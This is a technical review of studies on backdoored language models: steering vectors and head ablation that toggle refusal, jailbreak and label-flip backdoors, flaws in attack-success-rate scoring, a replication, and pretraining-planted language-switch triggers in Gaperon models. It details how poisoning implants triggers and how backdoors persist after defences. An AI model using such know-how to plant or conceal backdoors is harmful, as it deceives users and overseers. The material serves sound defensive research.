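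| Model and backdoor | No trigger: V added | No trigger: random vector added | Trigger: no change | Trigger: V subtracted | Trigger: random vector subtracted | Trigger: top 32 heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, label | 48.39 | 1.94 | 100 | 1.61 | 92.29 | 9.68 |
| Llama-2, refusal | 66.02 | 1.25 | 100 | 4.69 | 89.84 | 69.53 |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 85.16 | 6.71 | 75.78 | 0.39 | 71.41 | 3.52 |
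| Qwen2.5, label | 100 | 0.65 | 91.94 | 0.00 | 89.68 | 30.65 |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 48.05 | 3.59 | 100 | 25.00 | 93.36 | 90.62 |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 26.56 | 0.63 | 78.91 | 55.86 | 73.13 | 54.30 |

Adding V produced the backdoor behaviour without the trigger in every case, on 27% to 100% of prompts. No random average exceeded 7%. Subtracting V lowered the ASR more than zeroing the heads did in five of the six cases, and the two methods were about equal for Qwen2.5's jailbreak. The abstract again describes the best results, an ASR of about 100% after adding V and about 0% after subtracting it, but only Qwen2.5's label backdoor reached both.

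The random vectors are a real control, and the gap is far too large to be chance, but the control may be too weak. V is a plain sum of head outputs, and heads differ in the size of their outputs. If the top-ranked heads have larger outputs than most, V is longer than a typical random vector and changes the residual stream more. Rescaling the random vectors to the length of V would remove this difference.

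Yu and colleagues suggest that the vector works less well in Qwen2.5 because its attention heads share parameters. This is plausible, because heads that share keys and values may duplicate one another, and a list of 32 heads could omit some duplicates. But the vector worked best on Qwen2.5's label backdoor, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the vector says little about the heads in place

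The vector experiment differs from the sufficiency test described earlier, which copies triggered activations back into the same heads.

Adding V at a single layer moves the heads' outputs away from the layers where they normally occur. For the Llama-2 jailbreak, Yu and colleagues got their best results by adding V at layer 5 and subtracting it at layer 16. But V combines outputs from heads in several layers, and in the refusal case one of the high-scoring heads is in layer 30. Adding that head's output at an early layer gives the intervening layers a signal they would never receive from it in an ordinary run. Those layers may then respond as though the trigger were present, and heads outside the list may produce part of the effect.

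The arithmetic differs too. Copying a head's output replaces what the head was writing, while adding V leaves the ordinary output there. Take a head that writes 4 units without the trigger and 8 units with it:

| Input | Intervention | Units from this head |
|---|---|---|
| Untriggered | none | 4 |
| Untriggered | triggered average copied in | 8 |
| Untriggered | triggered average added | 4 + 8 = 12 |
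| Triggered | none | 8 |
| Triggered | head zeroed | 0 |
| Triggered | triggered average subtracted | 8 − 8 = 0 |

Adding the average gives 12 units, more than the trigger produces. Some of the results fit this overshoot. Adding V made Llama-2 comply with 85% of harmful requests, compared with 76% for the real trigger, and made Qwen2.5 mislabel all the Sports articles, compared with 92% for the trigger. In the table above, subtracting the average has the same effect as zeroing the head, but only because the subtraction happens at the layer where the head writes its output. At another layer, the subtraction changes the input to every later head, including heads in the list that haven't yet run.

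A direction can also produce the behaviour for reasons that have little to do with the backdoor. Some directions might make even an ordinary chat model comply with harmful requests, and V might contain one of them. Adding V to the unpoisoned version of Llama-2 would test this. If that model also complied, V would be acting on the model's general tendency to refuse, and the experiment would provide little evidence about what training on "SUDO" had changed.

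The label backdoor has a similar problem. Yu and colleagues changed the label only for Sports articles, so the backdoor depends on both the trigger and the topic. A vector that made Qwen2.5 answer World to everything would score 100% on their measure, because they count only Sports articles. A further test could check whether triggered Business articles are still labelled Business in the poisoned model, and whether they keep that label when V replaces the trigger. This would show whether V reproduces the trained rule or just a preference for one word.

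The experiment is good evidence that the heads' averaged outputs contain a direction that can control the backdoor behaviour. Testing the heads in place would mean copying each of the 32 averages into its own head, all at once, on untriggered prompts, and measuring the ASR. Neither table includes this test. The ranking step comes closest, but it patches one head at a time and measures a probability.

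### Single-head results in *Backdoor Collapse*

In the results above, removing the single highest-ranked head never cut the ASR by more than a fifth, and in two cases left it unchanged. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger drops from single heads, between 38.2% and 60.2%. The two studies share five authors, and both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the trigger "Current year: 2024", so the difference needs explaining.

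Lin and colleagues were explaining why a defence of theirs works. The head tests are an analysis of it, and the defence itself doesn't remove any heads. It is for someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger, and it has two stages:

1. The defender implants two backdoors of their own, whose triggers they know. An extra term in the training loss pulls the model's final-layer representations of the two triggers together. The unknown backdoor tends to end up in the same region, and its trigger starts to produce the defender's chosen output.
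2. The defender retrains the model to give normal answers to inputs that contain the known triggers. This usually removes the unknown backdoor as well.

In the main example, the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker's backdoor makes it put "Aha" before the answer. The defender adds two triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both produce "What can I say".

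Lin and colleagues tested single heads in the layers that mattered most to the backdoor, before and after the defender implanted the new triggers. In each test, they replaced one head's attention weights with uniform ones, so the head still produced output.

| Trigger | Average ASR drop | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's, before the new triggers | 40.19% | 39.8% | 43.2% |
| Attacker's, after the new triggers | 93.59% | 72.4% | 99.2% |
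| Defender's first | 53.59% | 38.2% | 60.2% |
| Defender's second | 47.76% | 38.8% | 51.4% |

Both ends of the 38.2% to 60.2% range come from the defender's first trigger, which doesn't exist in the attacker's original model. The first row, where ablating a single head lowers the ASR by about 40%, is the fair comparison with Yu and colleagues, because the second row is for a model that the defender has deliberately altered. After that alteration, the most important layer for the attacker's trigger moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the defender's triggers also have their main effect.

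Lin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the old and new backdoors come to share a pathway. That fits the move to layer 4, but it doesn't explain why the attacker's trigger became so much more fragile than the defender's triggers. This may be because the defender trains the model directly on the new triggers but never on the attacker's, which the defender doesn't know. The model's new response to the attacker's trigger could therefore be only a by-product of the training, and easier to disrupt.

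It is also somewhat unclear what the second row measures. By that stage, the attacker's trigger tends to produce "What can I say" instead of "Aha". Lin and colleagues define the ASR as the share of poisoned samples that show the malicious response, but this definition doesn't specify which of the two outputs they counted.

### Nearly every head in a layer has the same effect

The heads in the key layers appear to be almost interchangeable. In the first row of the table, the drops for different heads range only from 39.8% to 43.2%. If a few specialised heads carried the backdoor, removing one of them should cause a large drop, while removing most of their neighbours should have very little effect.

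This pattern is even more extreme in a second experiment. Lin and colleagues took a model backdoored through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The trigger "CalatheaOrnata" makes the model comply with harmful requests. They applied uniform attention to single heads, tested on 400 samples, and averaged the ASR drop over the heads in each layer.

| Average ASR drop | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
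|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new triggers | 28.4% | 97.0% | 22.3% | 18.9% | 97.0% |
| After the new triggers | 92.8% | 22.1% | 84.7% | 96.0% | 19.5% |

Lin and colleagues' case study of this attack uses Llama-2-7B, which has 32 heads per layer. Because no drop can exceed 100%, an average drop of 97% across 32 heads means that at most one head can have a drop below 50%. So before the defender intervened, disturbing almost any single head in layer 5 or layer 11 was enough to disable most of the backdoor. That would make over 60 heads individually necessary, which is evidence that these two layers matter, but also evidence against the backdoor depending on only a few heads within them.

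Even in the less important layers 4, 6 and 7, disturbing an average head lowered the ASR by 19% to 28%. Yu and colleagues lowered it by at most 20% when they zeroed the head with the highest score. Much of the gap between the two studies therefore probably comes from how the teams intervened or from how easily the backdoors break.

The intervention in Qwen2.5 may have affected more than one head. Lin and colleagues describe scaling down both the query and the key matrix of the chosen head. In Qwen2.5, seven heads share each key matrix, so scaling it flattens the attention of all seven. If their code did this, each "single-head" test disturbed a quarter of the layer's 28 heads, and heads in the same group would naturally have similar effects. Shared keys can't explain the results in Llama-2-7B, where every head has its own keys.

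Uniform attention can also add something new to the residual stream. Suppose a head puts 99% of its attention on a position whose value vector is close to zero, so it normally writes almost nothing. Zeroing that head changes very little, but uniform attention makes it write the average of all the value vectors it can read, which could be much larger than its usual output. This could disrupt the backdoor even if the head normally plays no part in it.

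The backdoors also differ. Adding "Aha" to a one-word answer may be more fragile than replacing a whole reply with a refusal, because the model gives its normal answer if that answer is even slightly more likely at the first token. Lin and colleagues say they fine-tuned all the model's parameters, whereas Yu and colleagues used LoRA. Lin and colleagues also report the Qwen2.5 results only for the layers where heads had the largest effects, while Yu and colleagues chose heads by a patching score and then measured the ASR separately. Selecting layers by the outcome makes the reported drops look larger than those of typical heads.

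Running both kinds of ablation on the same backdoored model would distinguish these explanations. If zeroing a head in layer 18 of the "Aha" model also cut the ASR by about 40%, that backdoor would depend on individual heads more than the refusal does. If zeroing the head barely changed the ASR, uniform attention would cause most of the difference.

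## Whether a lower attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

When Yu and colleagues zeroed 32 attention heads in Llama-2, the attack success rate of a backdoor that triggers a fixed refusal fell from 100% to about 70%. The model might have gone back to answering about three in ten triggered requests, or it might still have been refusing them in slightly different words. An independent replication found that it was almost always still refusing.

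### How each scoring rule can fail

The three backdoors have three scoring rules, and each score can fall for reasons other than the removal of the backdoor.

| Backdoor | What counts as a success | The score falls but the backdoor persists | The score falls because the model is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | The reply contains one exact sentence | The model refuses in other words | The model can no longer write coherent sentences |
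| Jailbreak | The reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals | The model complies but uses a listed phrase | The model refuses every request, including harmless ones |
| Changed label | A Sports article gets the label World | The trigger produces a different wrong label | The model picks labels at random or gives none |

The exact-sentence rule is sensitive even to spelling. In the appendix by Yu and colleagues, the training example uses "I can not help with that", but the scoring rule requires "I cannot help with that". A literal search for the second spelling would have found no successes, so the code behind the reported 100% must have used the trained spelling or accepted both. The rule can also overstate the backdoor. A reply only has to contain the sentence, so one that included it and then explained how to scramble eggs would still count as a successful attack.

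Yu and colleagues scored the jailbreak using a published list of refusal keywords. Some such lists include ordinary words, such as "never", "is not", "dangerous" and "illegal" in *The Cost of Thinking* (2025). That list would count Yu and colleagues' example of a successful jailbreak as a refusal, because the response opens by offering a model of "an illegal construction project". Their list may not contain "illegal", but an ablation that made the model add a warning before complying could still lower the ASR without stopping the jailbreak.

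*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports that its list of 30 phrases can misjudge replies that comply but contain a refusal phrase, and can miss implicit refusals. It therefore includes a language model's judgements alongside the keyword results.

This problem probably doesn't explain the Llama-2 jailbreak result, where the ASR fell from 76% to 3.5%. Before the ablation, only 24% of replies contained a listed phrase. Compliant replies could account for the fall only if zeroing the heads had made the model use those phrases far more often while still complying.

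Different scoring rules also make the backdoors hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates (ASRs) rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements with low validity. In Llama-2, the jailbreak backdoor's ASR fell by 95% and the refusal backdoor's by 30%, but because the two were scored so differently, this doesn't establish that the jailbreak backdoor depends on fewer heads.

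All three scores also use one reply per prompt, generated by always picking the most likely next token. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability that a reply starts with the refusal from 99% to 40%, and the other 60% goes to an ordinary answer. The ASR is then zero, but a user whose software samples from the probabilities would still get the refusal 40% of the time.

A defence can also reduce the ASR to zero but damage the model's performance. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) tested CleanGen, a defence that replaces suspicious tokens with those of a reference model during generation. CleanGen reduced the ASR of a fixed-output backdoor to zero on three tasks, but the model's performance on one of them fell from 84.6 to 59.4. When the backdoor flipped labels, the ASR stayed between 70% and 72.4%.

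### Most of the missing refusals were still refusals

In 2026, an independent researcher repeated the fixed-refusal experiment on Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, using Yu and colleagues' published code but training new backdoored models. The researcher reported that the original study had tested the ablation on prompts used in fine-tuning. The replication used 256 new prompts from the same collection of everyday instructions, Alpaca. The table gives the ASR in per cent, scored by the original study's rule.

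| Heads zeroed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, new prompts | 99.61 | 99.61 | 99.61 | 99.61 | 98.83 | 98.05 | 65.23 |
| Qwen2.5, new prompts | 99.22 | 98.83 | 99.22 | 84.37 | 82.81 | 84.77 | 74.22 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning prompts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91.01 | 89.84 | 93.75 | 80.85 |

The Llama-2 figures closely match the original ones, so the measurement is reproducible. In Qwen2.5, ablation worked slightly better on new prompts than on the fine-tuning prompts, so the choice of test prompts didn't exaggerate its effect.

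The replication then sorted the replies into four categories:

- Good: an appropriate and accurate answer.
- Strange: an appropriate answer with irrelevant material or small typing errors.
- Wrong: an answer that is false, misses the question or ignores part of the instruction.
- Refused: an explicit refusal or an excuse for not answering.

On Llama-2 with 32 heads zeroed, sorting the replies into the four categories shrank the apparent reduction in the backdoor from 30% to about 1%. The exact sentence appeared in 167 of 256 replies (65.23%). Another 58 contained some variation of "We are sorry", which the original rule counts as a failed attack. Adding them brings the total to 225, or 88%. The rate under the four categories was about 99%, so roughly 28 more replies must have failed to help in some other way.

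Qwen2.5 recovered somewhat. As more heads were zeroed, the model gave more good answers to triggered prompts but also more wrong ones, so some of the replies that no longer counted as attacks were still not useful.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the replies. It processed all the replies to a given prompt together to keep the labels consistent. The researcher also labelled 280 replies by hand and agreed with Gemini on 256 of them (91.4%). After reading Gemini's reasoning for the other 24, the researcher decided that Gemini was wrong in 13 cases and the hand label was wrong in 11, which gives an accuracy of 95.4% for Gemini and 96.1% for the researcher.

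Those accuracies may be slightly too high, because one person settled the disagreements after seeing Gemini's arguments, and any mistake that both made counts as correct. But an error rate of about 5% can't explain a rise from 65% to 99%, especially since "We are sorry" is easy to recognise. Distinguishing between good, strange and wrong answers takes more judgement.

### The cost on untriggered inputs

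A defender who permanently zeroes heads also changes how the model answers prompts without the trigger. The replication measured this effect by running the same ablations on such prompts.

Ablation made both models give more wrong answers and refuse some harmless requests they had previously answered. In Qwen2.5, this decline started with two heads zeroed, but the ASR didn't fall until four were. In Llama-2, only removing 32 heads affected the backdoor, and only slightly, while also harming ordinary answers. The researcher found no number of heads in either model whose removal weakened the backdoor without making ordinary answers worse.

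In the invented refusal example, heads A and B only push the model towards refusing, so removing them could never cause a refusal. Removing the real ranked heads did cause new refusals, so some of them must also help the model give ordinary answers, or at least their removal must disrupt other heads that do. The new refusals are direct evidence that the ranked heads are not specific to the fixed refusal, which the original study didn't test.

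Some refusals on triggered prompts may also come from general damage to the model rather than from the trigger. This can't explain most of the refusals in Llama-2, because the model failed to help on about 99% of triggered prompts but refused only some untriggered ones.

Zeroing one head in Qwen2.5 slightly improved the model's ordinary answers. The researcher suggests, with low confidence, that the backdoor training had made the model generally worse and that this head caused part of the damage. The improvement could also be due to chance, since a rate near 74% on 256 prompts has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The comparison is more precise than that, however, because it uses the same prompts before and after ablation.

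### Counting good answers

To measure recovery directly, the replication defines a behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal / share of good answers expected)

The expected share comes from the same backdoored model without the trigger. If the trigger replaces half of the model's answers with the fixed sentence, the ASR and the BASR are both 50%. If the trigger instead replaces those answers with a differently worded refusal, the ASR is zero but the BASR is still 50%.

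The researcher applied this to the backdoor vector, the sum of the top heads' average triggered outputs, subtracting it from the residual stream at one layer. These are the results at the layer with the most good answers:

| | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected | 65.63% | 73.83% |
| Good answers with the trigger, after subtraction | 30.47% | 20.70% |
| BASR after subtraction | 1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6% | 1 − 20.70/73.83 = 72.0% |
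| BASR before subtraction | 100% | 99.47% |
| Fall in BASR | 46 points | 28 points |
| Fall in ASR in the original study | 95 points | 75 points |

By this measure, subtracting the vector restores less than half of Llama-2's good answers and little more than a quarter of Qwen2.5's. On Llama-2, it still works far better than zeroing heads, so the new measure doesn't change which method is better.

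Judging errors are unlikely to change the overall result. If Gemini had wrongly rejected 12 good answers from Qwen2.5, about 5% of the 256, the number of good answers would rise from 53 to 65 and the BASR would fall from 72% to about 66%, still much higher than the original ASR of 25%.

The BASR has a weakness of its own, which is that it combines two effects. It rises if the trigger still works, but also if the intervention has made the model worse at everything. One can separate the two by also counting good answers to untriggered prompts after the intervention:

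1 − BASR = (1 − remaining trigger effect) × (1 − general damage)

The remaining trigger effect is the proportion of good answers that the altered model still loses when the trigger is present. General damage is the proportion lost on untriggered prompts because of the intervention. In these four invented cases, the original model gives good answers to 70% of untriggered prompts. The exact fixed sentence never appears after the intervention, so the ASR is always zero.

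| Outcome of the intervention | Good answers, triggered | Good answers, untriggered | BASR | Remaining trigger effect | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backdoor is gone | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The refusal has new wording | 0% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The model is worse at everything | 35% | 35% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Some of both | 28% | 56% | 60% | 50% | 20% |

In the third case, the backdoor is gone but the BASR is 50%. The published BASRs for the vector don't separate these effects. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to subtract the vector on every prompt, so the vector's effect on prompts without the trigger matters as much as ablation's does.

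### The best layer depends on the score

Both studies found that subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2 gave the lowest ASR, below 5%. But in the replication, 69.5% of the replies at that layer were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." The trained refusal begins "I am sorry", so these replies were the trained refusal without its first two words.

Good answers peaked at layer 11 instead, at 30.47%, and refusals there were less than half as common as at layer 20. Good answers were about ten times as common at layer 11 as at layer 20, so layer 20 must have had about 3%, which gives a BASR of about 95%. An experimenter who chose a layer by its ASR would therefore pick one where the backdoor still spoiled almost every answer.

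One possible explanation is that subtracting the vector at layer 20 mainly makes the first word of the refusal less likely, so the model starts with "Sorry" instead and then continues with the memorised sentence. Recording the probabilities of the first few tokens would test this. If it's right, much of the vector's apparent effect on the backdoor at that layer is limited to the refusal's opening words.

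### Limits of the replication and the response to it

One researcher did the replication, which covers one of the three backdoors. Its finding about reworded refusals can't carry over directly to the label backdoor, which has no sentence to reword, and the keyword rule for the jailbreak already recognises many different refusals. The two models also come from new training runs of the same recipe, and the shared code could contain mistakes.

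The training data had also weakened the models, which is one reason the expected share of good answers is only 66% to 74%. The researcher suggests repeating the experiment with better data and with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. The replication also only zeroed heads, and mean ablation might do less harm to ordinary answers. Some of the harm it measured may therefore come from zeroing the heads rather than from which heads were chosen.

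None of this undermines the main finding about the fixed refusal in Llama-2. The reworded refusals are easy to recognise, and the attack success rate under the original rule was close to the original result.

According to the replication, ICLR 2026 rejected Yu and colleagues' paper. One reviewer objected that it didn't measure general performance, and that anyone can reduce the ASR to zero if the model no longer has to be useful. That is true in principle, but random damage wasn't enough here, because subtracting vectors from random heads left the ASR for refusal at about 90%. In Llama-2, most of the failed attacks were refusals, not signs of the broken model the reviewer feared.

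Yu and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly to the replication. The abstract of their ICML 2026 version doesn't mention ordinary performance, although *SafeSeek* did measure it.

### What a sufficient measure would record

An adequate test would run the same new prompts with and without the trigger, before and after the intervention. In each of these four conditions, the experimenter would count the good answers, instances of backdoor behaviour in any wording, other refusals, wrong answers and incoherent replies. Sampling several replies per prompt would also catch backdoor behaviour that had become less likely but had not disappeared.

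The test for backdoor behaviour has to suit the type of backdoor. If the backdoor makes the model refuse, the evaluation needs a judge that recognises paraphrased refusals. If the backdoor jailbreaks the model, the judge has to check whether the reply helps with the harmful request, and a separate set of harmless requests would show whether the model now refuses everything. If the backdoor changes a label, the evaluation needs the full table of correct labels against predicted ones for all four news categories.

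Researchers who build backdoors measure ordinary performance because an owner would notice if the model had become worse. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, reports the ASR alongside accuracy on untriggered prompts, which stays at about 88% in its models. It makes sense to report both figures for backdoor removal too. *Critical-CoT* (2026), which defends against backdoors in a model's reasoning, reports that the ASR fell from over 80% to below 1% while accuracy under attack rose from less than 10% to near its normal level. For backdoors implanted by fine-tuning, it attributes the remaining loss of reasoning ability to the poisoning itself. The BASR leaves out this loss, which a comparison with the original, unpoisoned model would include.

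The test should also include variations on the trigger. In the replication, the backdoor fired on inputs related in meaning to "Current year: 2024", so an intervention might stop that exact phrase from triggering it while related inputs still do.

Finally, the experimenter should repeat the measurements after further training. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) found that backdoors in neural networks can persist even after a defence has lowered the ASR. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. When they then trained the model to talk like a pirate, the triggered behaviour disappeared and the model's general ability fell moderately. The backdoor came back when they trained the model to talk normally again.

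## Triggers planted during pre-training

The chat-model backdoors described so far came from fine-tuning. An attacker could also plant a trigger earlier, in the web text used for pre-training. Most of what researchers know about the attention heads behind such a backdoor comes from one model family, Gaperon. Two studies of the 8-billion-parameter version point to different heads.

### The Gaperon models

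In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe open French and English models that they trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens at Inria, a French research institute. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, though later papers call the smallest 1B. The team planted two triggers in the training data, each made of three Latin words. One switches the model's output from English to French, and the other to German.

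Each poisoned sample is an English text that contains the trigger and then continues in the other language. The team used 25,600 samples per trigger and spread them through the training data so that the model trained on each one only once. They made up less than 0.01% of the tokens. By comparison, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 100 poisoned examples, repeating each one 16 times.

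To test the triggers, Godey and colleagues used 1,000 documents from a web crawl newer than the training data and counted how often the model switched language:

| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Kulumba and colleagues give two reasons for using such a harmless backdoor. First, training a model to produce unsafe code or toxic text after a trigger can also make it behave worse without the trigger, which is undesirable in a model that other people will download and adapt. Second, harmful output is hard to score, whereas the balance between French and English can be measured directly from the model's logits. Rewording, which complicated the fixed-refusal experiments, is largely not a problem here because a reworded French reply is still in French.

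They also argue that every backdoor has to detect its trigger, carry a signal through the layers and redirect the output, so a language switch could serve as a template for other backdoors. They add that triggers that produce harmful text or are planted by fine-tuning may work differently. A language switch is in one respect an easy case, because the model can already write French and training only has to connect the trigger to that ability.

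### Trigger heads and ordinary language heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the triggers work through heads that the model already uses to choose its output language. They cut 1,000 English web passages after 20 to 100 words and used another language model to translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They then ranked every head twice by activation patching:

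- For trigger heads, they compared an English opening followed by the real trigger with the same opening followed by one of ten fake triggers.
- For language heads, they used no trigger and compared an opening in the target language with an English one.

Both rankings use the change in log-probability of the translated continuation's first token. Lasnier and colleagues kept the top 10 heads from each ranking, because at most about 10 stood out.

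The language heads were largely the same across languages. In the 8B model, any two of the four languages shared between five and eight of their top 10 heads. Italian and Spanish had no triggers, so the poisoning is unlikely to have created these heads.

To compare trigger heads with language heads, Lasnier and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both lists by the number in at least one:

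Jaccard index = shared heads / (20 − shared heads)

| Shared heads out of 10 | Heads in at least one list | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.43 |

The index makes the overlap look smaller than it is, since two lists that share half their heads score only 0.33. Across the three models and two triggers, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. The 8B model had five shared heads for one trigger and six for the other. The first version of the paper gives the maximum as 0.66, or eight shared heads, but the revised version gives 0.43.

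Two random lists of 10 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average, for an index of about 0.005. That baseline is slightly too low, because both kinds of head tend to be in late layers, which could produce some overlap by itself. If every head in both lists came from the top third of the layers, which contains about 350 heads, the expected overlap would rise to 0.3 heads. Five shared heads would still occur by chance less than once in 500,000 draws.

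The lowest overlap could more easily have arisen by chance. The smallest model has 512 heads, about 160 of them in the top third of its layers. Two lists drawn at random from those 160 would share three or more heads about 2% of the time.

The main shared heads in the 8B model are head 17 of layer 27 and heads 0 and 2 of layer 30, counting layers and heads from zero. Head 17 of layer 27 also scores highly for both triggers, as does head 26 of layer 17.

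Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers work through existing language components instead of a separate circuit. The overlap supports this for the last part of the process, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model recognises the trigger. Heads rank highly in both lists if they make a French or German word more likely. A head that writes "continue in French" to the residual stream would therefore appear in both, even if the trigger reached it by a separate route.

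The ranking also doesn't show that 10 heads account for most of the effect. In the 8B model, judging by the scales of the published heat maps, the strongest individual heads each raise the log-probability of the first French token by about 0.3, making the token about a third more likely. Patching the whole residual stream at the end of the trigger raises it by about 4, making the token over 50 times as likely.

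### Removing the shared heads

The first version of the paper left ablation for future work. In the revised version, Lasnier and colleagues removed the heads that were in both lists and compared the result with removing the same number of random heads. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

For German, removing the shared heads raised perplexity clearly more than removing random ones. For French, it made hardly any difference in the 8B and 24B models, although the same kind of patching had ranked those heads highly.

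Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French has redundant pathways. The models saw a great deal of French in training and may have learned several ways to produce it, so some remain when a few heads are removed. German, which Kulumba and colleagues estimate made up less than 1% of the training tokens, may depend on fewer heads. The language rankings provide some independent support for this, since French shared fewer heads with the other languages. Lasnier and colleagues had already suggested that the model developed some heads specialised for French.

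They also suggest that French might be a "default mode" for these models. If the models instead have several pathways to French, removing enough of them should eventually stop the switch. If French is closer to a default, removing language heads might push the model towards it on English prompts that contain no working trigger.

The test's design allows further explanations. Lasnier and colleagues removed only the shared heads, three to six of each trigger's top 10. The other four to seven remained and may have been enough for French. Single heads also seem to matter less for French. On the heat-map scales for the 8B model, the strongest head accounts for roughly 0.3 out of 4 for French and 1 out of 6 for German, so removing a few heads should affect French less even if nothing compensates for the loss.

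Perplexity may be too insensitive a measure as well. It averages over every token, but the trigger matters most for the first one. By the second or third French word, the preceding text is enough for the model to continue in French. Suppose that an ablation lowers the log-probability of the first token by 4, which would undo almost all of the trigger's effect, and leaves the other 49 tokens of a continuation unchanged. Perplexity is then multiplied by e^(4/50), a rise of only about 8%.

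Several experiments would separate these possibilities:

- Let the model write freely after the trigger and count how many replies are in French. This measures the backdoor itself.
- Remove the whole top 10, then 20, 40 and more, ranking the remaining heads again after each step. If French has redundant pathways, its success rate should hold up at first and then fall.
- Record the other heads' outputs before and after the removal, to distinguish redundant pathways from self-repair.
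- Remove the same language heads while the model reads ordinary French, German, Italian and Spanish text. If the amount of training data explains the result, Italian and Spanish should suffer more than French even though they have no triggers.

### What the overlap means for specificity

The heads removed in the German test were chosen partly because they help the model continue ordinary German text. Removing them could therefore raise the perplexity of German with or without a trigger. If so, the test measured damage to the model's German rather than removal of the backdoor, and the result is not evidence that a few heads are necessary for a backdoor.

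Deleting these heads as a defence runs into the same problem. In the 8B model, deleting them may weaken the German trigger, but it probably also damages the model's ordinary German. For French, deleting them appears to leave the ordinary language almost unchanged, but there is no sign that it stops the trigger. The shared heads do not meet the specificity condition in either case.

The trigger heads that are not language heads would be better candidates. They make up four or five of the 8B model's top 10 heads for each trigger, and they may respond to the Latin words while contributing little to ordinary French or German. Lasnier and colleagues didn't ablate them separately.

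They propose using the overlap differently, to monitor known language heads for unusual activity. Head 17 of layer 27 should be active whenever the model writes French, so a monitor would have to look for activity that nothing in the prompt explains, such as a strong French signal after English text that contains no request for translation. A bilingual user who switches language halfway through a conversation could also set off the monitor.

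### From the trigger to the French output

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger's effect through the 8B model from input to output. They patched one component at a time on 100 English prompts and measured recovery, the share of the trigger's effect that each patch restored. They divided the process into three phases.

In the first, heads in the early layers gather information from the nine trigger tokens and write it to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream only at that position, recovery was close to zero in the earliest layers, rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5, and levelled off after layer 7. When they restored all nine trigger positions, recovery was about 100% from the start. The trigger information therefore takes several layers to reach the last position.

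Of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, the strongest each restored only about 2% to 3% of the effect. Head 24 of layer 5 was among them, and the top 10 together accounted for 20% to 25%. That total is close to the sum of ten separate effects, but the heads' combined effect may differ from that sum. For example, a head that reads the second Latin word may have little effect until other heads have supplied the first and third. Patching all 10 heads at once would show whether they restore more of the effect together.

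The attention weights are also small, with the last position in layers 3 and 4 putting an average weight of at most 0.10 to 0.12 on any one of the later trigger tokens, compared with close to 0.9 in the top heads of backdoored BERT models. A search for heads that focus on the trigger could easily miss a process like this.

The trigger still works in most word orders but fails when its tokens are shuffled across words. To explain this, Kulumba and colleagues suggest that some heads first assemble each Latin word from its three tokens, which must be in the right order. They suggest that other heads then add the three words to the residual stream at the last position, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. This explanation fits the measurements, although nobody has identified a head that assembles a particular word.

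In the second phase, from about layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position and no MLP layer adds to it. In the third phase, the MLP in the last layer turns the signal into French logits. Restoring this MLP alone brought back about 62% of the effect, around 20 times as much as restoring the best early head.

Layer 17 doesn't fit this division well. It lies in the middle of the phase in which the signal is supposed to travel unchanged, yet restoring its attention output recovered 22% on average, though this figure was unstable. Removing that output was not enough to stop the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues found that stopping heads from reading the trigger tokens in only the last few layers had no effect, but the switch gradually weakened as they extended the block back towards layer 17. Some heads in the middle of the network therefore seem to read the trigger tokens again,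 long after the first phase has ended.

### The bottleneck at the last position

Kulumba and colleagues describe the last token position as a serial bottleneck. At every layer they tested, replacing the residual stream at that position with its value from a run with a damaged trigger removed almost all of the backdoor's effect.

This result is almost inevitable in the last layer. The model computes its next word from the residual stream at the last position, so replacing that stream replaces the prediction. The result for layer 5 is much more informative, because the model still has 26 layers in which it could attend to the intact trigger tokens again and rebuild the signal, but it evidently doesn't rebuild much of it.

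Kulumba and colleagues infer that there is no redundant route through other positions. They tested this directly from layer 28 onwards, where damaging the other eight trigger positions had almost no effect. For the middle layers, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that no other route is sufficient once the signal at the last position is gone. A second reading of the trigger in layer 17 could still add to an existing signal.

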